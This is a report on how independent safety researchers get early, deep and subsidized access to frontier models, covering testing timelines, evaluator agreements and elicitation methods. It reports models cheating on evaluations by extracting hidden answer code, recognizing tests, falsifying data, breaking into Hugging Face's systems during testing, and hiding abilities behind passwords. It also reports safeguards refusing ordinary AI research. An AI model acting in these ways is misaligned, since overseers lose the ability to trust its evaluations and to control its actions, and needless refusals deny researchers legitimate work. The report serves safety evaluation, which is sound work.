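# Early, deep and subsidized access to frontier AI models for independent safety researchers

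## What is researcher access, and what do early, deep and subsidized each add?

Researcher access is the permission and technical means for people outside an AI company to test and study its models. The issue arises mainly with frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, because their developers (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) mostly keep them on their own servers. Independent researchers, meaning those who study a model without working for its developer, can run only the tests that the developer's arrangements allow. Developers test their own models and publish results, but *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), objects that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate those results because companies do not release reproducible evaluations.

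### What a paying customer gets

The baseline is an ordinary customer's access. The customer sends prompts to a released model through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to the company's servers) and receives text in return. The company charges its list price, keeps its safeguards on and can close the account of anyone who breaks the terms of use.

Technical terms describe most of what the customer does not receive. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Unlike the weights, they change with each prompt. The last step of that computation gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.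 A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Fine-tuning is further training, here on examples the researcher chooses.

Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. Companies often hide this text from customers or show them a summary instead. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a model of this type. A system card is a report that a company issues with a model to explain how it tested the model. The o1 card covers safety evaluations, attempts by outsiders to provoke harmful behavior, and tests under OpenAI's policy for severe risks.

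Safeguards are measures meant to keep harmful output from users, mainly training that makes the model refuse some requests and filters that screen prompts and answers. A reduced-safeguard version of a model has weaker safeguards or none. One kind is the "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. Such models are also called "railfree".

### Three separate ways to widen access

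Early access means having a model before the public does, whether during training, while only the company's staff use it, or shortly before release. Deep access means anything beyond a public user's inputs and outputs, such as the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, a version with reduced safeguards, or internal records. The term is broader than the black-, gray- and white-box levels common in the literature, which rank access by how much of a model's internals the tester can reach. Subsidized access means that a company, government or funder pays some or all of the cost. A company can grant any one of these without the other two, and their effects differ considerably.

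Suppose a three-person team wants to know whether a new model deceives its users. The team needs evidence that the model had the right answer available but gave a wrong one, because a false answer alone could be a mistake.

With public access, the team can measure how often a released AI product deceives in staged conversations. For example, it can instruct the model to act as a shop's assistant and mention a fault in an item on sale. A simulated customer then asks about faults, and the team counts the denials. When the team has not supplied the truth itself, it cannot tell a lie from an error. It also cannot tell whether a good result is due to the model or to a filter in front of it. Repeating the count is difficult too. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that most developers were not open enough about model versions and the filters they added,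 which hinders reproducible research.

Early access gives the team the same API some weeks before release, and nothing else. OpenAI offered roughly this in December 2024, when its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited use to safety research and reserved the company's right to review prompts and answers and to stop the access. The team can run the same count as before, but the company can still retrain the model or postpone the release when it hears the result. The result can therefore inform the decision whether to release the model as it is, but early access doesn't help the team find out why the model gives a false answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model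 may change significantly in its last weeks before release, so the team may have measured a version that is never released.

With deep access alone, the team gets the model only once it is on sale, but can read its raw chain of thought for signs that it worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one. With activations, the team can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for internal patterns that accompany lying. With fine-tuning, it can train a copy of the model toward honesty and examine the questions on which the copy and the original disagree. Anthropic researchers who compared honesty techniques in 2025 reported that the best ones involved prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general anti-deception data. Any customer can write such a prompt, which is a reason not to overrate deep access. A probe can also mislead, because it may respond to something that merely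 accompanied lying in the team's examples. Still, of the four packages, this one bears most directly on the difference between an error and a lie, though it comes too late to inform the release. A reduced-safeguard version would help less here than in a test of weapons knowledge, because a lie from a version that nobody can buy is weak evidence about the version on sale.

Credits alone give researchers more of the same access the public has. If a model deceives in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a team needs about 3,000 conversations. For one that occurs once in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. At a hypothetical price of ten cents a conversation, the first study would cost $300 and the second $30,000. A company with millions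 of users has good reason to care about the rarer behavior. Credits therefore let the team study rare deception, if it can recognize deception from the text alone. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a program mainly of this type, which gives alignment researchers free API credits.

| Package | What the team can find out | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
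| Public access | How often the released product denies facts in its own instructions | Lies about anything else; rare lies |
| Early only | The same, in time to affect the release | Whether a false answer is an error or a lie |
| Deep only | Whether the right answer was present inside the model or in its reasoning | Whether the company should have released it |
| Credits only | How often rare deception occurs | Anything that the text of the answer does not reveal |

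More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues use different categories (access to the model, information about it and time to test it) and conclude that these "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, prompting alone is very unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior, even if the tester has the full training data. But they allow for some substitution. Log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples, so a team with this deeper access can manage with less time and, by the same reasoning, less money. Credits, however, can't make up for getting access only after a model's release.

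Companies also combine these kinds of access. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, both early and deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol by providing the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought for an evaluation before release. The access came under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

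### The 2024 list of demands

Researchers asked for most of this access before any company had a settled policy on it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked for ways to let outsiders do safety research on models whose weights stay with the developer. They interviewed researchers and surveyed earlier studies, and found that insufficient access often limits research and that the kind of access a project needs depends heavily on its field.

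In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then tracking AI companies' safety practices, published *AI labs can boost external safety research*. He asked companies for early access, fine-tuning, helpful-only versions, the option to turn off filters, log-probabilities, activations and API credits. He also listed what each company had provided by then, which is sorted below into early, deep and subsidized access.

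| Company | Early | Deep | Subsidized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None listed | One outside researcher | Free API use for some grantees; credits of about $1,000 for some researchers |
| Google DeepMind | None listed | Weights of Gemma, a smaller model; nothing on frontier models | None listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, for a few safety researchers | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5; of GPT-4 for some academics; later of GPT-4o | None listed |
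| Meta | None listed | Weights of Llama | None listed |
| Microsoft, xAI | None listed | None listed | None listed |

A shorter companion post, *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, considered why companies held back. Stein-Perlman's main explanation was that companies do not want headlines about researchers getting their models to do frightening things. Others had suggested to him that companies withhold access so that safety researchers will have to work for them, but he doubted that this mattered much. He accepted that some kinds of access could amount to leaking the weights, but thought companies could give a moderate number of researchers limited access and still keep control. He also raised the idea of researchers sending code to the company, which would run it on the model and return the results.

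These posts describe 2024, and parts of them are now outdated. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) covered similar topics company by company. It identified Anthropic's one exception as Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had received employee-level access, and noted that OpenAI by then sold a form of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to the public. METR's 2026 evaluation included a reduced-safeguard version and the raw chain of thought. But these went to one evaluator for one model, whereas Stein-Perlman had asked on behalf of safety researchers in general.

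### Studying a model and using one

Researchers want strong models as tools as well as subjects of study. The three-person team might use one model to write its 3,000 test conversations and grade the answers from a different model, which the team is testing.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, is mostly about this second purpose. It argues that outsiders will soon do much of their work through AI systems, so if they can't use the same models as company staff, they will get less research done. The post lists five causes of this gap, in order of expected severity: (1) the company never releases its best model; (2) it releases the model late; (3) safeguards block legitimate work; (4) prices are too high or rate limits too strict; and (5) outsiders cannot fine-tune the model for their own tasks. Early access would address the first two, deep access the third and fifth,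 and subsidy the fourth.

How far a delay sets outsiders back depends on how quickly AI progress accelerates. If the factor by which AI systems speed up research grows at a constant exponential rate, a three-month lag always leaves outsiders behind by the same multiple. If it grows faster than that, the multiple increases each year. The post uses figures from a forecasting model in which the best internal system speeds up software research by a factor of 2.8 in June 2028, compared with perhaps 2 for a system three months older. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9. The author expects this to overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work is less like software development, and the numbers depend on a forecast of very rapid acceleration. The post's ranking of causes is also open to dispute. The author did not expect safeguards to matter much, but commenters replied that they already did.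 One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and another, who does strategy research, said that Anthropic's Fable model blocked ordinary work reasonably often. These reports are anecdotal, but they come from people who were trying to do the research.

The same discussion shows how easily the two purposes are confused. Saying that METR "has access" to GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that METR may test it or that METR's staff may use it for their own research. One commenter argued that the two purposes matter about equally but require different kinds of access, and that fine-tuning and seeing the model's internals are much more important for studying a model than for using it as a tool. A researcher who uses the model as a tool mainly needs the best model early, at an affordable price and without needless refusals.

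### Four groups of outsiders

The obstacles facing the three-person team depend heavily on where its members work. All of them, however, have to contend with the fact that outside access to frontier systems remains at the developer's discretion and often amounts to prompting through an API, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues.

Government institutes tend to get the most access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release under voluntary agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites both as examples of deeper access in practice. The usual constraint on teams at these institutes is time. According to Charnock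 and colleagues, the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute's mandate can also limit what its teams study. The American center turned toward national security in 2025, so a study of how a chatbot treats ordinary customers may not fit its mandate.

Contracted and nonprofit evaluators include METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend) and the cybersecurity firm Irregular. They can get access that is both early and deep, but the agreements that come with it constrain them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose the reviewers. Even the METR staff who now work inside Anthropic must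 accept narrowly defined redactions, although the company cannot veto their findings.

Academics can usually publish what they like, but they lack deep access. Mozilla found that many APIs offered sampling and fine-tuning, but researchers often had no access to base models (models before they are trained to be assistants) or to the filters around the released product. A university team that wants activations therefore tends to work on models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried full white-box access on a closed model. A team studying deception in an open model could learn a great deal and still have to guess whether the result holds for the closed model it set out to test.

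Unaffiliated researchers start with the same access as any customer and may have trouble keeping it. They pay for their own samples unless a credit program accepts them, and credits do not exempt them from usage rules. The Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that Anthropic's standard usage policies still apply. A test for deception may look like misuse to whoever monitors the account. Some companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. Mozilla judged that existing safe harbors might not be enough to stop legal risk from deterring research, and researchers with no employer have no legal department to consult about that risk.

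## How early can outsiders test a model, and what does the extra time allow?

Outside testing can begin while a company is still training a model, while only the company's staff use it, in the weeks before release, or on release day. The later it begins, the fewer decisions a bad result can still affect.

### What a finding can change at each stage

When outsiders test a checkpoint during training, the developer can still change the model itself. If they find that it cheats on programming tasks, for example, the developer can look for exercises that reward cheating and correct them before further training reinforces the habit. But later training may also remove the fault or add others.

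Some outsiders have had access of this kind. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects statements about testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. According to one, from OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behavior from a model) received snapshots from different stages of training starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute, in a 2025 survey of AI companies, that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints of its o3 model. However, an "early checkpoint" could have been saved only a few days before the final version.

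Once company staff start using a model, a finding can change which employees may use it, which systems it can reach and how closely the company monitors it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra-based models had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, before internal use. OpenAI then restricted their use for a period before staff could use them more widely as coding agents. These were the company's own tests, but an outside evaluator with access at the same point could inform these decisions too.

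In the weeks before release, the company can strengthen its filters, limit who gets the model or postpone the launch. It can also retrain the model, but then someone has to repeat the tests, which gives the company a reason to respond to a late finding by adding a filter instead. Most of the outside tests with known dates took place at this stage.

Once a model is released, testing mainly adds to public knowledge. The company can still adjust its filters or withdraw a model it hosts, but customers have already had access, and nobody can recall published weights. The company can also correct its claims about the model. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, and METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk on March 12. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match a revised version METR had received on March 3.

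### Lead time and working time

Early access can be measured by lead time, the days between first access and release, or by working time, the days evaluators can spend on tests. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release on August 7. It evaluated the model for three weeks and gave preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to respond. METR got access to o1-preview nine days before its launch in September 2024 and finished its tests in six days.

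Testers can also have less working time than their access dates suggest. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Only six of those eight days were weekdays. Rate limits can reduce working time further. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single API connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators had rate limits, though higher ones than the public's.

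The table below gives both quantities where they are known. Many of the figures come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes the original documents. It is a weaker source than those documents because an AI model did the initial research, and miclchen then made spot checks and corrections. The last row is a case of no access, in which Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

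| Model and release | Evaluator | Lead time | Working time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Most of the work in one week | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | miclchen, citing the system card and a research paper |
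| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | About 2 weeks | 2 weeks; preliminary findings after 10 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | miclchen, citing the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not stated | miclchen, citing the system card |
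| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | None | Ticong |

The shortest working times in the table are from 2026, and some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks. But the table can't establish a trend, because companies disclose only some of these periods and the rows cover different evaluators doing different work. Sources can differ even on a single test, as with o3, for which OpenAI's system card gave 15 days and METR gave three weeks. These figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

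Of the lead times in the table, only GPT-5's is as long as the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls appropriate for most serious risks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported to the Future of Life Institute that an evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks, but it declined to name its evaluators, so the claim is hard to check. xAI reported that it had commissioned no independent testing before release for the dangers it had prioritized.

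### What evaluators can do with more days

Suppose a full test run takes two working days, and any fault in the test means running it again from the start. A team with three days can complete one run and has no time to correct a fault. With five days, it can complete two runs and correct one fault, but if the second run reveals another, it has to report a flawed result or none. With twenty days, it can complete ten runs, which leaves room for up to nine corrections or repeats.

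Now suppose the team also needs ten days to build a new test. With twenty days it can still complete five runs, but with five days it can't finish building the test. So when time is short, teams drop new tests first. Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release but had less time than that to test it. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment of the model. Existing tests are also becoming less informative. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognize them.

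Elicitation, getting a model to show the most it can do, usually suffers next. Evaluators try different prompts, tools and instructions because a poor setup may cause a low score. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much results can depend on such details. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the cheating attempts.

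METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An obvious next step would be to change the wording and rerun the tasks, which takes days. Rerunning them might not have been enough here, because METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable for estimates as high as 270 hours.

Short testing windows also leave less time for repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Two earlier OpenAI models had failed to complete the attack, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts but only 27% in three, so a team that stopped after three would probably have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

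Fast access can make up for some of the lost time, mainly by letting testers run the same tests more often. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, including two with a high-volume connection, and completed 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, plus 20,000 control runs. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Given the number of runs, chance is unlikely to explain this apparently large improvement. But in Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned in 41% of samples that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the limited testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, according to OpenAI's card. Apollo would have needed different tests, rather than more runs of the same ones, to find out whether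 Astra would behave as well when it did not suspect a test.

### OpenAI's open call in December 2024

The evaluators in the table are all specialist organizations or government institutes, but OpenAI's early-access program of December 2024 was open to safety researchers in general. Its models included o3-mini. OpenAI suggested that researchers build evaluations for dangerous capabilities or develop controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause serious harm, preferably harm that widely used models could not yet cause. It described the program as an addition to its formal safety testing and red teaming. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, three weeks after the date on the terms.

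Under those terms, researchers could not use the outputs to train a model, so a team could count deceptive answers but not use them to train a classifier that detects deception. OpenAI could also stop access at any time and promised no minimum period, which was probably the most serious problem for a researcher planning several weeks of work. Researchers did not have to give OpenAI feedback, but the company could use any they gave without restriction.

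It is difficult to tell how much the program achieved. When OpenAI described the testing of o3 to the Future of Life Institute, it named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs, but no one from the open call. The question was about organizations that OpenAI had commissioned, however, so the omission is weak evidence about individual applicants. OpenAI did not say in its answer how many people it accepted or what they found.

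### METR's argument for testing before internal use

Lead times are measured back from a model's release date. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is the wrong date to build a testing system around. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

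METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. AI agents working inside the company could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. They might do this even during training.

The risk of theft also makes training harder to reverse than release. A company can take a model off its API to stop misuse by customers, and stop using it internally to end the risks from internal use. But someone can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

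At a minimum, METR wants companies to test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely internally. It also wants them to forecast capabilities before training and to secure their weights before developing more powerful models. It still considers pre-release testing necessary, because this can prevent customers from causing harm.

This is only a partial argument for outside access, because a capability test does not stop a thief or restrain a misaligned agent. METR recommends security and monitoring for those problems. An early outside test can show how strong those protections need to be, and an evaluator who is allowed to publish can also tell the public.

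An incident in July 2026 supports METR's main point. During safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. In his view, a capable misaligned model will already cause harm in training or internal evaluations. But the harm in July happened during a test, so moving outside tests earlier would help only if evaluators can contain the model. Chan thought that earlier tests, better isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container.

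### Four companies' internal models

METR put part of its proposal into practice in early 2026. It had announced plans to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time (METR, 2025). The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) was the first result. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, and METR published the report in May. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

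METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report. They saw a draft one week before the planned publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable influence over the result. A company could leave the project without METR telling the public, up until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and they removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment. It set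 a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Even so, these terms gave METR more freedom than it had a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but readers had to trust METR's informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material.

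Regular assessments also don't depend on release dates, so an evaluator can examine a model that a company keeps for internal use for six months or never releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at public release. However, a dangerous model could come into use between two assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, which leaves a gap of about five months after the first. METR has also continued to test individual models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to its *Updates*.

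### Why companies resist long testing periods

A long testing period can delay a release. Twenty business days is four weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, a company that waited four weeks after finishing each model would lose much of the time before its next one, and a competitor that did not wait could release first. Because outside testing is voluntary, evaluators have little power to insist on more time. Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he regarded short testing periods and limited API access as results of that dependence.

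Outside testing also takes up company staff time. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI staff had to set up the access, prepare a setup guide for outside assessors, update the answers to a questionnaire and review the report. The four-company assessment probably took more work. METR thanked the companies' staff for "substantial effort" on a process without an established template. Some of this work should shrink with repetition, since a company can reuse a setup guide, but answering questions and investigating unexpected results will take time in every evaluation.

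The strongest technical objection to earlier access is that the company has more time to change the model after the tests. In 2025, for example, METR spent seven days testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A company can avoid this by giving evaluators the finished model, but then every day of testing either delays the release or comes too late to affect it.

Splitting the testing period would reduce the problem. In the earlier example, the team could spend sixteen of its twenty working days building and fixing its tests on an early checkpoint while the company finishes the model. It could then spend the last four days running the full set of tests twice on the final version. The company would wait four working days instead of twenty, and the early work would still be useful if the model changed, because the tests would be ready.

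SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 came close to this arrangement. According to OpenAI's card, SecureBio tested two checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released version. But it planned to do so after the release, too late for the results to affect whether OpenAI released the model.

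## What can researchers learn from deeper access that prompting alone does not show?

With deeper access, researchers can read the model's reasoning before an answer, measure how likely some other answer was, or fine-tune the model and see how it behaves afterward. More time with prompting alone lets them repeat or improve their prompts, but they still see only the text the model returns. Of the deeper methods, fine-tuning has the best experimental support so far. The evidence for reading a model's internals is mixed, and for some questions prompts are enough.

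*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for deeper access. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, and a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Testers can therefore prove that a problem exists, but if they find none, it may only be because nobody tried the right prompt. Their choice of prompts also affects the result, and a company that knows the prompts can train the model to respond well to them without fixing the underlying fault.

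White-box testers, who have full access to a model's internals, can still run every prompt-based test, so in principle they can't learn less than testers who only have prompts. But their time is limited, and studying internals leaves less of it for prompting. The practical benefit depends on whether the extra methods find more in the time available. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive and that techniques for interpreting internals were still imperfect.

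### The raw chain of thought

When a model fails a task, evaluators often can't tell whether the task was too hard or the model refused or held back. If the raw chain of thought contains a correct solution but the final answer does not, the model was able to solve the task. Charnock and colleagues give this as one reason to show evaluators the raw chain of thought. Another is that evaluators could spot dangerous reasoning in it.

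A plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought is good evidence of cheating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model can reach an answer by steps it does not write out. Penalizing suspicious reasoning during training can weaken that evidence further, since the model may learn to leave such reasoning out of the text and behave as before. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favor that the company had refrained from training against the chain of thought.

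### Versions with fewer safeguards

When a standard model refuses a question about pathogens, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on that wording, but not what the model could have answered. A reduced-safeguard version shows what someone could get from the model after defeating the safeguards. Suppose the standard version answers 10 of 200 dangerous questions correctly. If the reduced-safeguard version answers 150, the safeguards are blocking many correct answers, and the company needs to know how easily people can get past them. If it answers 12, the model has little dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to block.

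Safeguards can also block research that is not dangerous. In the comments on the mid-2026 forum post about model access, several safety researchers complained about the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cover some AI research as well as cybersecurity and biology. A METR employee wrote that always working under these safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict filters on AI research. Outside organizations could apply to company programs for looser cybersecurity safeguards, but a commenter who mentioned these programs knew of none for AI research.

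Others doubted that the problem was common. One researcher called Fable unusable for some work, saying it blocked anything involving pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), even on toy models. Another had used about two million tokens (fragments of text) on experiments with small models and a non-standard design. This person had kept the wording neutral and reported no trouble with the filter, and asked to see the blocked prompts. The first researcher then conceded that they had tried fewer prompts than they remembered. The refusals they could document came in a long conversation begun with a different Claude model, so something earlier in it may have triggered the filter. A third person tried to provoke refusals with questions about AI training and succeeded only when biology came up.

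Nobody in the discussion measured how often refusals occur, but the evaluators' complaints deserve some weight because a test of AI research ability consists largely of the requests that such filters look for. The researcher whose prompts were blocked had also stopped using Fable for this work, fearing that the safeguards might quietly worsen some answers. The discussion contained no evidence of this, but if it happened, it would be harder to notice than a refusal, and evaluators with only the public version could mistake a degraded answer for a lack of ability.

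### Log-probabilities and rare responses

Sampling becomes expensive when a behavior is rare. If it occurs in a fraction *p* of responses, the number of responses a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*, which gives 300,000 responses for a behavior that occurs once in 100,000. A team that sees no case in 300,000 responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 100,000. To estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of about 10% of its value, the team needs roughly 100 cases, which takes about ten million responses.

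Log-probabilities make this sampling unnecessary for any one response that the team can write down in advance. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has 20 tokens and each has a probability of one half, the model will produce it about once in a million attempts. A team would need about 3.1 million samples, by the formula above, for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the API also returns log-probabilities for text that the team supplies, the team can run the model over the response once and calculate its probability.

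However, this gives the probability of one exact wording, and a model can usually express the same behavior in many wordings. Suppose a shop assistant model denies a fault once in 100,000 conversations, using 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of one in 100 million, so a team that checks only one will underestimate the behavior's probability by a factor of 1,000. The team can check more wordings, but it can't list them all.

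Log-probabilities help most when there are only a few possible answers. If a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 70%, a single pass shows this directly, while 100 samples would give an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The advantage is smaller for models that reason before answering. The probability of their final answer depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to run, so researchers still have to sample many chains of thought.

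### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning helps researchers tell whether a model lacks an ability or merely fails to display it. If the model answers well after training on a few examples, too few to teach it the subject, it probably had the ability already.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover abilities deliberately hidden in a model. The models performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully. It could also recover other abilities, even ones locked with a different password. But the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than the people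 who would write them.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompting with tampering, which alters a model's weights or activations. They started from an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which correctly answered 70% of the questions in a test of hazardous biology knowledge. They trained versions of it with eight methods for removing that knowledge and saved each version at eight stages of training. Adding one published model gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompting methods and six tampering methods.

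The removal method with the best overall score reduced the model's accuracy to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt-based method raised it only to 28%, while the best tampering method raised it to 66%. Testers who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt-based method on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed a prompt-based method that most of the researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

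Fine-tuning more likely recovered biology knowledge the models still had than taught it to them again. No run used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and for six of the eight removal methods, a single step raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points.

For open or stolen weights, these results describe the danger directly, since anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them. For a model behind an API, they are a cautious estimate and may greatly overstate the danger, because a customer without fine-tuning access may never find a prompt that works as well. Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results improve predictions of the worst result from prompting. With four predictors, adding the tampering results raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. All their models came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

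Charnock and colleagues cite this study and *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, as evidence that altering a model can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses. Casper co-wrote the 2024 argument, the tampering study and Charnock's paper, so they are not independent endorsements of deep access.

### Activations, gradients and full weights

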